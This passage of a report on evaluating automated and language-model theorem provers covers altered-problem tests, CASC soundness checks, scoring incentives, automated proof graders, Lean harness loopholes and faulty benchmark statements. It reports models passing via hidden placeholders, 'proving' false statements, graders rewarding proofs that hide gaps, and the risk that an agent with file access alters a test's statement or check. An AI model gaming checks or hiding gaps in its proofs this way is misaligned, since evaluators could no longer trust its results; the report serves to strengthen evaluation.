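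The renaming results also show how noisy single attempts are. The median model failed on about 40% of the renamed problems whose originals it had solved, yet its overall score barely changed. At that rate, a model that solved 50 of 100 originals would fail on 20 of those 50 after renaming, so it would have to solve nearly 20 others that it had failed before. Counting only the losses would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm done by renaming. Reordering a problem file similarly causes SAT and SMT solvers to lose some problems and gain others.

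A small drop in scores after variables are renamed doesn't rule out memorisation. A model that has learned a solution can still recognise the problem when "r" becomes "monument", just as a program can match a scrambled prover input to its original. Altering the problem so that its answer changes guards better against recall, but it also tests whether the model can adapt a method.

### The same mathematics with other definitions

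Most Lean benchmarks rely on Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, and developers train provers largely on proofs that use it. Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TaoBench*, tested whether provers could work without Mathlib's definitions. They took 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean version of his textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many concepts, including the natural numbers, from scratch. They supplied the definitions needed for each exercise and translated each exercise into an equivalent statement using Mathlib's definitions. Annotators experienced in Lean checked the pairs and corrected 33 of the translations.

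A model counted as solving an exercise if Lean accepted any of its attempts. Specialised provers had 128 attempts and general-purpose models had eight, so results are best compared within each row of the table.

| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, without written reasoning | 128 | 38.0% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 41.3% | 69.3% |
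| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37.3% | 70.7% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22.0% | 50.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52.0% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46.0% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47.3% | 70.0% |

The specialised provers lost 26 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 lost 13 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 15. With Tao's definitions, GPT-5.1 did better than every specialised prover despite having far fewer attempts. A ranking based only on Mathlib problems would have placed GPT-5.1 below most of the specialised provers.

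The loss grew with the number of new definitions. On the 35 exercises without any, the specialised provers averaged 67% in Tao's version and 68% in Mathlib's. On the 34 exercises with ten or more, they averaged 6% in Tao's version and 53% in Mathlib's. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the provers, trained on Mathlib, cannot use unfamiliar definitions well even when given them.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the two versions can also require different amounts of work. In one exercise, the prover must show that if a property holds for n, and holds for m whenever it holds for m + 1, then it holds for every number up to n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's natural numbers and in none with Tao's. Mathlib supplies the basic facts about addition and order, but in Tao's version the prover has to establish them first, so a person would also need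 a longer proof. Adding proofs of these facts to Tao's version would show how much of the gap is due to the extra work.

Models can find a familiar definition harder to use than an unfamiliar one. In an exercise about a function squeezed between two others with the same limit, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B found two proofs with Tao's explicit definition of a limit and none with Mathlib's more familiar but more abstract one.

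In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) reformulated problems but left Mathlib unchanged. Their benchmark has 321 undergraduate and graduate problems, 298 of them in Lean, and experts wrote equivalent versions of 30. In one original problem, the prover must show that the set of all weighted averages of three points is a certain triangle. The new version describes the same set as the smallest convex set containing the points.

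Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six problems only in their original form and none only in their reformulated form. For DeepSeek-R1 the counts were four and zero, and for GPT-5.4 they were two and one. Yuan and colleagues suggest that new wording disrupts the proof patterns a model has learned or its search for a useful theorem. They acknowledge that the counts are small but note that most models show the same imbalance.

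The evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests. If a reformulation were as likely to help as to hurt, a split of six to zero in either direction would occur about 3% of the time, so seeing one among 14 systems is not very surprising. GPT-5.4's result provides no evidence. Six systems have identical counts of four and two, and several are versions of the same provers, so they may be failing on the same few problems. The reformulated problem about three points may also need an extra step, because the prover has to connect the smallest convex set containing the points with weighted averages.

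### Whether the gaps persist in 2026

The strongest models now handle most superficial changes well. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in 13 reversible ways, such as reversing the word order or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, and told the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well as before. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the disguised prompts, which lowered its score but doesn't show that it couldn't do the mathematics. Models with downloadable weights had average losses of up to 54%. Some of this may be due to the limit on answer length, because the researchers counted every answer that reached it as wrong.

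Training can also make small models less sensitive to wording. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave models three paraphrases of each problem and 16 attempts at each paraphrase. Qwen3-4B answered all three paraphrases correctly at least once for 26% of the problems before the later stages of training, and for 84% afterwards. Reinforcement learning brought no such improvement in another model, so the benefit depends on the training method.

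Deeper changes remain harder, at least for the models tested. Hao and colleagues found that changing a problem's setting still hurt a newer model's performance much more than renaming did. The tests with Tao's definitions used general-purpose models from late 2025, and none of these experiments with altered problems included GPT-6.1 Sol or Opus 5.5.

### Keeping a test withheld

Entrants in CASC hand over their provers before the organiser releases the new problems. An evaluator testing a model available only through a company's servers has to send the company every problem. The company could keep the text and train a later model on it, so a problem is fully withheld only the first time it is used. A contract can forbid the company from keeping or training on the problems, but the evaluator usually can't check whether it complies.

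The danger is small when a test is used once, soon after its problems appear. Balunovic and colleagues acknowledge that a company could in theory update a model between a contest and their test, but they argue that training takes much longer than the few hours or days available. The risk grows when evaluators reuse a private test for years, since they send the problems to a company each time they test a new model. Evaluators can reduce this risk by replacing the problems often. Dekoninck and colleagues can produce a monthly set of final-answer questions for about $100 in model calls and a day of human review.

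Running language models on company servers also makes it harder to keep a fixed model for comparison. An organiser can store an old prover and rerun it ten years later, as CASC does with Prover9, but a company can withdraw an old model or change how its servers run it. When Dekoninck and colleagues first tested OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS models through outside services, the services ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. The researchers noticed because they couldn't reproduce OpenAI's scores, and then ran the models on their own computers. They could not have done this with a model available only from its developer. A later change in such a service could look like a difference between old and new problems.

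## Checking that a reported proof is a proof

Withholding the problems does not help if a system can score on them with a wrong proof. After the 1998 contest, CASC's organisers found that some entrants had been unsound, meaning they could report a proof of something that does not follow from the axioms. In 1999 the organisers disqualified a system after announcing it as a winner.

A contest can easily miss such faults because they don't lower the score. In CASC's theorem divisions every conjecture follows from the axioms, so the answer "theorem" is always right. If a programming mistake makes a prover sometimes drop a condition from a statement, the statement becomes stronger, so the prover reaches a contradiction sooner and solves more problems. An organiser who counted only "theorem" answers would rank the faulty prover above the repaired one.

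CASC used to count those answers. It now requires an acceptable solution for each one, which is why E finished above iProver in 2025.

### Testing provers on false conjectures

Before the contest, Sutcliffe gives non-theorems (false conjectures) to the provers in the three theorem divisions, and theorems to the systems in the fourth. A prover passes if it stops without reporting a proof or runs out of time. If it reports a proof of a non-theorem, its developer must repair it by a fixed deadline or withdraw it.

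Testing a prover on non-theorems finds common faults but can miss rare ones. If a fault makes a prover claim to have proved one non-theorem in 200, a test of 100 non-theorems has about a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of missing it. The organisers would need about 600 non-theorems for a 95% chance of catching it.

After the contest, the competition organizers check the systems for unsoundness by running them on the whole TPTP library. If they find a prover unsound before they publish the competition report, they disqualify it unless someone can show that the fault did not affect the contest. Even this larger test can miss faults, because a faulty prover that claims to have proved a true theorem gives the right answer however bad its reasoning is. Only the library's non-theorems can produce a visibly wrong claim.

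A long record without known bugs is some evidence that a prover is sound, but only for the version with that record. Taprogge, Sariyanto and Steen, in *A light-weight proof checker for TSTP refutations*, point out that developers may introduce new bugs at any time and that old ones can go unnoticed in complex programs for years. Nobody has yet found a bug in the prover Otter, which they attribute partly to nobody developing it any more.

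### Checking the proofs

A proof in CASC is a list of statements, each with the names of its parents, the earlier statements from which the prover derived it. The competition's panel decides which proofs are acceptable. A program called GDV checks their structure. Every statement must have a unique name, no statement may be derived from itself, directly or indirectly, and the proof must start from the problem's own statements and end at the conjecture or at a contradiction.

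A wrong proof can satisfy all of these conditions. Take the axioms from the first section, that zero is even and that the number after an even number is odd, and the false conjecture that one is even. A faulty prover might print this proof:

1. Zero is even (axiom).
2. If x is even, then s(x) is odd (axiom).
3. One is not even (denial of the conjecture).
4. One is even (from 1 and 2).
5. Contradiction (from 3 and 4).

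The names, parents and ending are all correct. The error is in line 4, because lines 1 and 2 show only that one is odd. A checker has to examine the logic of that step to find the error.

GDV pioneered a way of doing this for proofs from many different provers. It uses a trusted prover to try to prove that each new statement follows from its parents. Taprogge and colleagues note that this requires a new search each time, so the trusted prover may fail on a correct step. Their own checker, Nörgler, also looks for countermodels, situations where the parents are true and the new statement is false. For line 4, the ordinary numbers are a countermodel. Finding a countermodel shows that the step is wrong, whereas a failed search for a proof does not show whether the step is correct.

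CASC also requires the steps of a proof to be reasonably small. Otherwise, a prover could print a single step that derives a contradiction from all the axioms and the negated conjecture. For a true theorem that step would be correct, but checking it would amount to proving the theorem again. In 2026 Sutcliffe began reporting the largest number of parents in any step, averaged over each system's proofs, and the rules now forbid listing parents that a step does not use.

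Contradictory axioms cause a different difficulty, because any statement can be proved from them. A contributor's mistake in writing down a theory may therefore create a problem whose proof is valid but worthless. Taprogge and colleagues include a test of whether the axioms can all be true together among the checks that make a proof informative.

### When guessing pays

Disqualification suits CASC because a sound prover should never give a wrong answer. The organisers of SV-COMP, a software verification competition, expect some mistakes and subtract points for them. Each tool has to decide whether a program meets its specification. In recent years, a tool has earned two points for correctly answering that the program does and one for correctly answering that it does not. It loses 32 points for wrongly answering that the program meets its specification and 16 for wrongly answering that it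 does not. An answer of "unknown" scores zero.

Suppose a tool cannot verify a program but its developer believes, with probability p, that the program is correct. The expected score from answering "correct" is

2p − 32(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 32/34, or 94.1%. For the answer "incorrect" the sum is p − 16(1 − p), and the threshold is 16/17, which is the same.

Suppose a tool has verified 80 of 100 programs as correct, for 160 points, and is stuck on the other 20. If it answers "correct" for all 20 and is right on 19, it gains 38 points and loses 32, so its total rises to 166. If it is right on only 18, it gains 36 and loses 64, and its total falls to 132. If 96% of the programs in a test were correct, a tool could average 0.64 points per program by always answering "correct", without analysing any of them.

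SV-COMP reduces the temptation to guess by requiring evidence. According to its *Call for Participation*, a tool must supply a witness whether it reports an error or reports that there is none. If it reports an error, the witness describes a path through the program that leads there. If it reports none, the witness contains facts that help another tool repeat the verification, such as a condition that holds on every pass through a loop. When a right answer earns points only after a separate program has confirmed its witness, a tool that guesses without one earns nothing and can lose points if it is wrong.

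The programs that confirm witnesses, called validators, can be wrong too, so SV-COMP also ranks them. In 2026 UAutomizer came first overall for C programs, followed by CPAchecker and Goblint. All three also compete as verifiers, so an error in how a tool models C could affect both its answer and its check of that answer. Using several validators reduces this risk, but for the recently introduced SV-LIB format, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports three verifiers and only one validator.

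The SAT Competition can demand more, because its problems are simpler. If a solver finds a formula satisfiable, it prints the values that make it true, and anyone can substitute them. If it finds the formula unsatisfiable, it prints a certificate that a small program can replay. For example, take these four conditions:

- A or B
- A or not B
- not A or B
- not A or not B

The certificate needs only the line "A", followed by a contradiction. To check "A", the checker assumes that A is false. The first condition then requires B and the second forbids it, so A must be true. The third and fourth conditions now require and forbid B, and this contradiction completes the proof. The checker never has to search or choose. Researchers have formally verified some checkers of this kind.

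Certificates take time to produce and check. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) won the 32-core track in 2026 with a version of its solver Mallob that solved 300 problems, 18 more than the runner-up. KIT (2026) also entered a version that checked its proofs while it ran. This version did much worse overall, but some of the gap may be due to its different underlying solvers rather than the checking.

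First-order provers have no equally simple certificate. SAT developers agreed on a small set of inference rules, but Taprogge and colleagues report that none of the leading first-order provers fully follows the proposed common standards. Some provers can translate their proofs into a language that has its own small checker, as proof assistants do. This gives high certainty, but developers must do a lot of extra work and the prover must record every detail.

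### ProoVer, a contest for proof checkers

If checkers decide which proofs count, the checkers need testing too. ProoVer, the first contest for programs that verify the proofs of automated provers, took place alongside CASC on 27 July 2026. Julie Cailler and Simon Guilloud organised it. According to the announcement, *ProoVer-2026* (2026), the contest would use a mixture of valid proofs and "evil" ones containing deliberate errors. ProoVer's website says the participants supply both kinds.

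ProoVer's *Proof Structure* allows a checker to send an ordinary step to an outside prover with only that step's parents as premises. The checker may not use the outside prover to re-prove the whole conjecture. Otherwise, it could accept a flawed proof after showing only that the theorem is true.

The checker must verify some steps itself. One is Skolemization, which replaces the claim that something exists with a name for it. From "every number has a larger one", a prover may write "f(x) is larger than x", where the name f(x) depends on x. It must not write "c is larger than every x", because that would make one number larger than all of them. An outside prover cannot check such a step by testing whether it follows from the statement it was derived from. Even the correct version does not strictly follow, because f is a new name that could have meant anything.

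The organisers deliberately left part of the definition of a correct proof open and made dealing with edge cases part of the task. This tests whether a checker handles unexpected input, but reasonable developers might disagree about whether a borderline proof is correct.

According to ProoVer's *System Design & Delivery*, each checker had 30 seconds per proof to assess 50 valid and 50 flawed proofs.

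| Checker's answer | Valid proof | Flawed proof |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +1 | −10 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 |
| Reject | −1 | +2 |

A perfect checker would score 150. One that accepted everything would score 50 − 500 = −450, because the large penalty for accepting a bad proof reflects how dangerous that is. But a program that rejected everything without reading it would score 100 − 50 = 50, a third of the maximum.

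The scheme therefore discourages guessing that a proof is valid, but not guessing that it is flawed. If a proof is valid with probability p, accepting it has an expected score of 11p − 10, which is positive when p is above 91%. Rejecting it has an expected score of 2 − 3p, which is positive when p is below 67%. Giving up, which scores zero, is the best choice only between those two values. Suppose a checker verifies 30 valid proofs, finds the error in 25 flawed ones and cannot decide about the remaining 45, of which 20 are valid and 25 are flawed. It scores 30 + 50 = 80 if it gives up on those 45, and 80 + 50 − 20 = 110 if it calls them all flawed. If the penalty for rejecting a valid proof were two points instead of one, rejecting every proof would have an expected score of zero on a test with equal numbers of valid and flawed proofs.

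GAPT, by Fabian Achammer, Martin Riener and Stefan Herzl, appears to have won ProoVer. TU Wien Informatics reports that the university was recognized for "developing the best proof checker", but does not name ProoVer or give scores. FORSYTE's *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026) reports that VaLeaDate, another checker from the same university, won an award as the most valuable benchmark contributor. Winning alone does not show whether GAPT accepted any flawed proofs, or how much it gained by rejecting proofs it could not decide.

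### Asking language models to prove false statements

Most tests of written proofs, like a CASC theorem division, ask for proofs only of true statements, so they can't show whether a model would "prove" a false one. *BrokenMath*, a benchmark that Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev published in 2025, uses false statements instead. They took problems from that year's mathematics contests, had a language model turn them into plausible but false statements, and had an expert review the results. A model fails if it "proves" the false statement instead of pointing out the error. The best model they tested, GPT-5, did this 29% of the time. Newer models may do better.

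The benchmark resembles CASC's soundness test but requires more. A sound prover can pass CASC's test without establishing that the conjecture is false, because its search never reaches a proof. A language model has no such built-in protection when it writes prose, and the request for a proof suggests that the statement is true. To do well, the model has to recognise the error despite that suggestion.

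CASC's organisers demand a repair after a single false proof, because it reveals a fault in a program that should have none. Applying that standard to language models that write proofs in prose would rule out all of them. The rate of false proofs is a more useful measure for these models, but its practical meaning depends on how many false statements a model is given.

Suppose a mathematician gives a model 100 conjectures, half of which are false. The model correctly proves 40 of the 50 true ones and writes convincing but invalid proofs of 29% of the false ones, or 14.5 on average. About 27% of its reported proofs would then be wrong. On a contest paper containing only true statements, the same model would solve 80% of the problems, and its tendency to "prove" false statements would not show. Research is closer to the mixed set of conjectures, because nobody knows beforehand which ones are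 true.

### How well automated graders judge written proofs

Someone must read a written proof to know whether it is right. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) includes the AI solutions and the referees' reports, so other mathematicians can look for errors the referees missed. But no team of experts could grade the millions of attempts a model may make in training, so developers want language models to do it.

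*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely such graders agree with experts. Five people with experience of the Putnam or national olympiads marked, from 0 to 7, 435 proofs that three models had written for 145 contest problems. On the 41% of proofs that more than one expert marked, the experts were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, and they settled their remaining disagreements by discussion.

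Ma and colleagues tried six models as graders, and OpenAI's o3 did best in a single reading. The table shows how much its marks depended on the materials it was given.

| Materials given to o3 | Within one point of the experts | Average error in the model's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution and marking scheme | 76.5% | 0.0 |
| Marking scheme only | 72.8% | −0.4 |
| Reference solution only | 65.3% | +0.5 |
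| Neither | 49.5% | +0.9 |

All six graders were too generous without help. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 1.5 points too many and GPT-4o gave 2.6 too many. This bias is worse than random disagreement because marking more proofs does not average it out. If a grader overlooks gaps in fluent arguments, the model that writes most fluently gains the most, and a developer who uses the marks as a reward will train a model to hide gaps in its proofs.

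The researchers' final grader combined several readings by a strong model that had both kinds of material. Its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average, only slightly less than the 0.96 for a single reading by o3. When the grader picked the best of 16 attempts at each problem, the experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points. The choices of a simple grader that judged proofs only right or wrong averaged 2.48, and the experts' own choices averaged 4.62.

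BTA's *INSAIT and ETH Zurich Present Most Extensive Study of AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* describes a larger collection of more than 5,000 AI-written solutions that experts had labelled for correctness. It similarly reports that reasoning models were approaching the experts' performance at judging them. Judging correctness is easier than marking from 0 to 7, since a grader doesn't have to decide how much credit a partial argument deserves.

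Both studies used models from 2025, and current models are probably better graders. But the materials they are given may still limit them. Contest problems come with official solutions, from which someone can write a marking scheme. A model's proof of an open conjecture comes with neither, and every grader in the table's study did worst, or close to it, when it had neither. An evaluator could test an automated grader the way ProoVer tests checkers, by inserting known errors into correct proofs and counting how many of the altered proofs it accepts.

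### What the kernel guarantees

Lean's kernel removes the need for graders because, unless it has a bug, it accepts a proof only if the statement follows from the axioms the proof uses. An evaluation harness, the software that runs a test and counts the successes, still has to confirm that the proof is complete, that it uses no unwanted axioms and that it proves the assigned statement. These checks don't establish that the statement means what its author intended.

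Lean can accept an incomplete proof. People who write Lean proofs often leave a placeholder for a missing part while they work on the rest. Lean treats the placeholder as an assumption that can prove anything, and normally prints a warning. A harness that detects the warning counts the attempt as a failure.

A bug in Lean 4.9.0 sometimes suppressed the message that a proof relies on a placeholder, so at least three incomplete proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed as successes. The bug was outside the kernel, which had made no false inference. Lean still recorded that the result depended on the placeholder, but a harness that relied on the usual messages did not check that record.

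Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found that this was not an isolated accident. They tested three provers on four benchmarks and used Lean to list the assumptions behind every proof that passed. Only the small, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had invalid passes, and only on PutnamBench. The table compares it with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, which had none. In whole-proof sampling, a model writes complete proofs independently of one another, while in tree search it also proposes intermediate steps and concentrates on the promising ones.

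| Method | Attempts per problem | DeepSeek before the audit | DeepSeek after the audit | Goedel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 18 |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 22 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 26 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 36 |

The invalid passes reversed a ranking. With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek appeared to lead Goedel by 44 problems to 36, but after the audit it trailed by 25 to 36. The invalid passes also exaggerated the benefit of extra attempts. In whole-proof sampling, going from 32 attempts to 128 appeared to add five solved problems for DeepSeek but actually added one. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the invalid passes to tree search, but they suggest that it could increase their number in a model that already produces them.

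In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu checked 635 published proofs of miniF2F problems, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. None contained a placeholder. All 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the Kimina proofs also passed a stricter check. The other eleven used a Lean command that runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the result. This does not make them wrong, but a reader has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

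Neither audit found an invalid pass on miniF2F, although Vamshi and Yang saw the DeepSeek model occasionally produce attempts there with the suspicious features. They found the invalid proofs on PutnamBench, which ProofGate's 635 proofs did not include. ProofGate also examined proofs that the developers had chosen to release, whereas Vamshi and Yang generated new ones and inspected every success. Finding no invalid proofs in a published set is therefore good evidence that those proofs are valid, but it does not show that the same model's passes on another benchmark will be.

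ProofGate reports that the files released as Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs contained only the problem statements, with placeholders instead of proofs, so there was nothing to audit. When Vamshi and Yang ran the smaller Goedel model themselves, none of its successful proofs contained placeholders. This is reassuring about the model but cannot confirm the published score. CASC avoids the problem of missing proofs because a prover must print its proof to get credit.

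### Building the checks into a harness

Searching a proof's text for forbidden words is a weak safeguard. The invalid DeepSeek proofs had passed both compilation and the standard search for the placeholder's name. Using Lean to list the assumptions the finished theorem depends on is more reliable, because the result does not depend on how the proof is worded.

Some evaluators now combine these methods. Hatfield (2026) described on the Lean community's forum a system that treats every warning as an error, rejects 19 forbidden terms and inspects the assumptions. The mathematician Johan Commelin replied that Comparator was "the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs". Comparator takes the official statement separately from the submission, checks that the submission proves that statement using only permitted axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again. Without this separation,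 an AI agent with access to the test's files could alter the statement or the check.

Replaying a finished proof, which means running it through the kernel again, is practical even for enormous proofs. *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for grading how thoroughly people have audited a Lean proof, cites an independent replay of the Riemann hypothesis proof, which has 175,187 modules. A replay guards against faults in the software around the kernel, but if it uses the same kernel, it will repeat that kernel's mistakes. Using a second kernel written by different people would also protect against those mistakes.

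Evaluators could also borrow CASC's soundness test and include false statements in a Lean benchmark. False statements have no valid proof, so any success would reveal a fault in the harness, even one nobody had thought to look for. Evaluators can estimate how many they would need from Vamshi and Yang's figures. With tree search and 128 attempts, 19 of 659 PutnamBench problems (2.9%) had been counted as solved only because of invalid proofs. If false statements produced invalid passes at the same rate, 100 of them would reveal the fault about 95% of the time. With 32 independently written proofs per problem, the rate was only 0.6%, and 100 false statements would miss the fault more often than not.

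## Checking that benchmark statements say what was intended

A perfect proof checker would still accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Most benchmark problems begin as ordinary mathematical prose, and a person or a language model translates them into Lean. Lean's kernel checks a proof against the translation, not the prose. If the translator omits a condition, the formal statement may be false, in which case no system can prove it. If the translator omits part of the conclusion, a system can get credit without solving the original problem.

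### A missing condition and a contradiction

A problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad concerns 997 points in a plane. Join every two of them with a line segment and colour its midpoint red. The task is to show that there are at least 1,991 red points. Human readers assume that the 997 points are all different, but an early Lean version in CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, did not require this. All 997 could be the same point, which gives only one midpoint, so the formal statement was false. The repaired version adds the condition

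`Function.Injective points`

which means that points with different labels are in different places. The early version also counted each point as the midpoint between itself and itself. For 997 evenly spaced points on a line, this gives 1,993 red points instead of 1,991. If the maintainers had added only the missing condition, the problem would have been slightly easier than the original, so they removed the extra midpoints too.

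Another CombiBench problem concerns an endless repeating sequence of the letters a and b. For example, the sequence abbabbabb… repeats every three letters and also every six, so its smallest period is three. To express that N is the smallest period, the translator required that no number below N be a period. But moving a sequence by zero places never changes it, so zero always counts as a period in Lean. No sequence can meet the translator's condition, and anything follows from a contradiction. A language model derived the contradiction in a few lines and so "proved" the theorem without doing any combinatorics. The faulty condition was

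`∀ N' < N, ¬ Periodic W N'`

or "for every N' below N, the sequence W does not have period N'". The correct condition applies only to values of N' above zero. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe both errors, which CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected.

### What automatic checks find

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for common mistakes and ran them on 13 released variants of five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. The programs produced 4,833 warnings on 10,318 statements. In 398 cases they also produced computer-checkable evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample.

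Many warnings arise because Lean assigns a value to operations that mathematicians leave undefined. Dividing by zero gives zero, as does taking the square root of a negative number. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 is zero. In one problem, the solver must find the day t, from 1 to 6, on which t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is t = 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The translator used natural numbers, so Lean computes 4 − 24 as 0 and the formula gives 180. The correct answer therefore makes the formal statement false. When the checking program finds such an operation, it tries to prove that the operation is harmless, for example that a divisor cannot be zero, and issues a warning if it fails.

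The 4,833 warnings across 10,318 statements do not mean that 47% of the statements are faulty. The 13 variants include copies and subsets of one another, so the same mistake can count several times. For example, two miniF2F variants contain identical statements, and each accounts for 74 warnings. One statement can also trigger several warnings, and some warnings are false alarms. When the researchers checked 55 ProverBench warnings by hand, they found that 13 were harmless.

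The 398 certified defects also need careful interpretation. Half of them, 199, are axioms that ProverBench's files assume without proof. A prover could exploit such an axiom by citing it, but the axiom may well be true. The programs found counterexamples in 79 cases, 55 of them in the full version of FormalMATH.

Automatic checks also miss most errors of meaning. In the original ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate textbook exercises, the programs certified only five defects among 371 statements. *Ground False*, an audit that combined Lean checks, a language-model judge and human review, found that 104 of 367 ProofNet statements (28%) were mathematically false. Another 100 were not false but differed from the exercise, so 56% were unfaithful. The two audits may have used slightly different copies of ProofNet, but that could hardly explain the difference between 5 and 104.

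*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) analyses one of the unfaithful ProofNet statements. The exercise concerns vector spaces over either the real or the complex numbers, but the Lean version covers only the complex ones, so a prover could get full credit without proving the real case.

*Ground False* applied the same procedure to six benchmarks besides ProofNet and found that the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%, depending on the benchmark. It attributes the differences mainly to how carefully people had prepared each one.

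### How defects change scores

False statements lower the highest possible score. Because 104 of ProofNet's 367 statements are false, even a perfect prover could solve at most 263 of them, or 72%, unless the evaluators also gave credit for disproofs.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how much such defects lowered two provers' scores. They took 20 problems with certified defects from four benchmarks and corrected the statements by hand. Neither prover had solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Most of the 20 problems were therefore too hard for these provers even when stated correctly, and the defects had lowered their scores by only three and two points.

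Weakened statements have the opposite effect. The two kinds of error can cancel out, as an invented benchmark of 100 problems shows. Translation errors make 10 of its statements false and 20 too easy, and the other 70 are faithful. The second column of the table gives the score each prover would get if all 100 statements were faithful.

| Prover | True score | Solved of 70 faithful | Solved of 10 false | Solved of 20 weakened | Reported score |
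|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 42 | 0 | 18 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 56 | 0 | 19 | 75 |
| C | 30 | 21 | 0 | 12 | 33 |

Prover A loses six points on the false statements and gains six on the weakened ones, so its score is accurate only because the two errors cancel. B loses eight points and gains three, so its score is five points too low. C loses three and gains six, so its score is three points too high. These errors shrink B's lead over C from 50 points to 42.

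*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports the same two effects in miniF2F. It identifies 16 unprovable statements among the benchmark's 488, 13 of them in the test half, and corrects more than 300 Lean statements in all. Many of the other corrected statements had been easier than the original problems. For example, a 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad problem requires proving an inequality about the sides of a triangle and finding when equality holds. The Lean version left out the second part.

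The next table shows how the corrections affected DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the 244 test problems. The last two rows are calculated from its overall percentages.

| Problems in the original version | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 13 unprovable | 0 | 5 |
| 40 simplified | 36 | 29 |
| 45 excessively simplified | 37 | 27 |
| 146 others | 106 | 105 |
| All 244 | 179 | 166 |

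The prover gained five problems that had been impossible and lost 17 that had been too easy. Its score fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which understates the defects because the gains offset some of the losses. The other four provers' scores fell by six to ten points. All five kept the same ranking, so the original miniF2F was a better guide to their relative strength than to how many contest problems each could solve.

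The errors matter more when a system starts from prose, as a human contestant does. Ospanov and colleagues combined DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B with an autoformalizer, a model that translates problems into Lean. With the original miniF2F, Lean accepted a proof for 69.7% of the test problems, but the score fell to 40.2% when the researchers gave no credit for proofs of oversimplified problems. With the corrected problems, the two scores were 63.5% and 60.2%.

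Defects also distort tests of autoformalizers. Evaluators often compare a model's translation with the benchmark's own. Only 163 of ProofNet's 367 statements were faithful, so under a strict comparison a perfect translator could match about 44% of them. A worse translator could get credit for repeating the benchmark's mistakes.

### Several versions of one benchmark

Corrections help only if people know which version a score refers to. Besides the original miniF2F, there are versions from the Draft, Sketch, and Prove project, the developers of Kimina-Prover, and the company Harmonic, as well as a port to Lean 4 by Kaiyu Yang. Ospanov and colleagues added a simplified version, which keeps the answers in the statements, and a competition version, in which the system must often find the answer as well as prove it. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, papers often do not specify which version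 they used.

Comparing scores from different versions of miniF2F can reverse a ranking. Goedel-Prover-V2 leads DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B by at least six points whenever both are scored on the same version. But DeepSeek's prover looks slightly better if its 73.4% on the original test set is compared with Goedel's 72.5% on the competition version.

A newer version is not always more faithful. Harmonic restored the missing part of the 1983 Olympiad problem. But in another problem, which defines a * b as aᵇ + bᵃ and asks for 2 * 6, Harmonic dropped the definition and stated only that 2⁶ + 6² = 100. Harmonic's statements also circulate with two different splits into training, validation and test problems, so a developer using one split may train on problems that someone else uses as a test.

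Lean's library, Mathlib, also changes. ProofNet originally spelled out the conditions for a perfect set because Mathlib had no definition of one. A later version of ProofNet uses the definition that has since been added to Mathlib. The two definitions are interchangeable on paper, but in Lean a prover must prove that they agree before it can apply results about one to the other. A prover's score may therefore change between versions even when both statements are faithful.

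### Who can judge a translation

Language models can compare a formal statement with the prose, but their judgements vary widely. Ospanov and colleagues examined translations of the miniF2F test problems by Herald, an autoformalizer. When Herald had up to 128 attempts at each problem, an automated judge accepted 97.5% of its translations, while Lean experts accepted 62.7%. When Herald had only one attempt, the judge accepted 49.6% and the experts 55.3%. More attempts give an error-prone judge more chances to accept a bad translation, which may explain part of the reversal.

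Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested how well AI systems translate 227 textbook statements. A majority of the human reviewers accepted at least three translations that Lean showed to be unfaithful.

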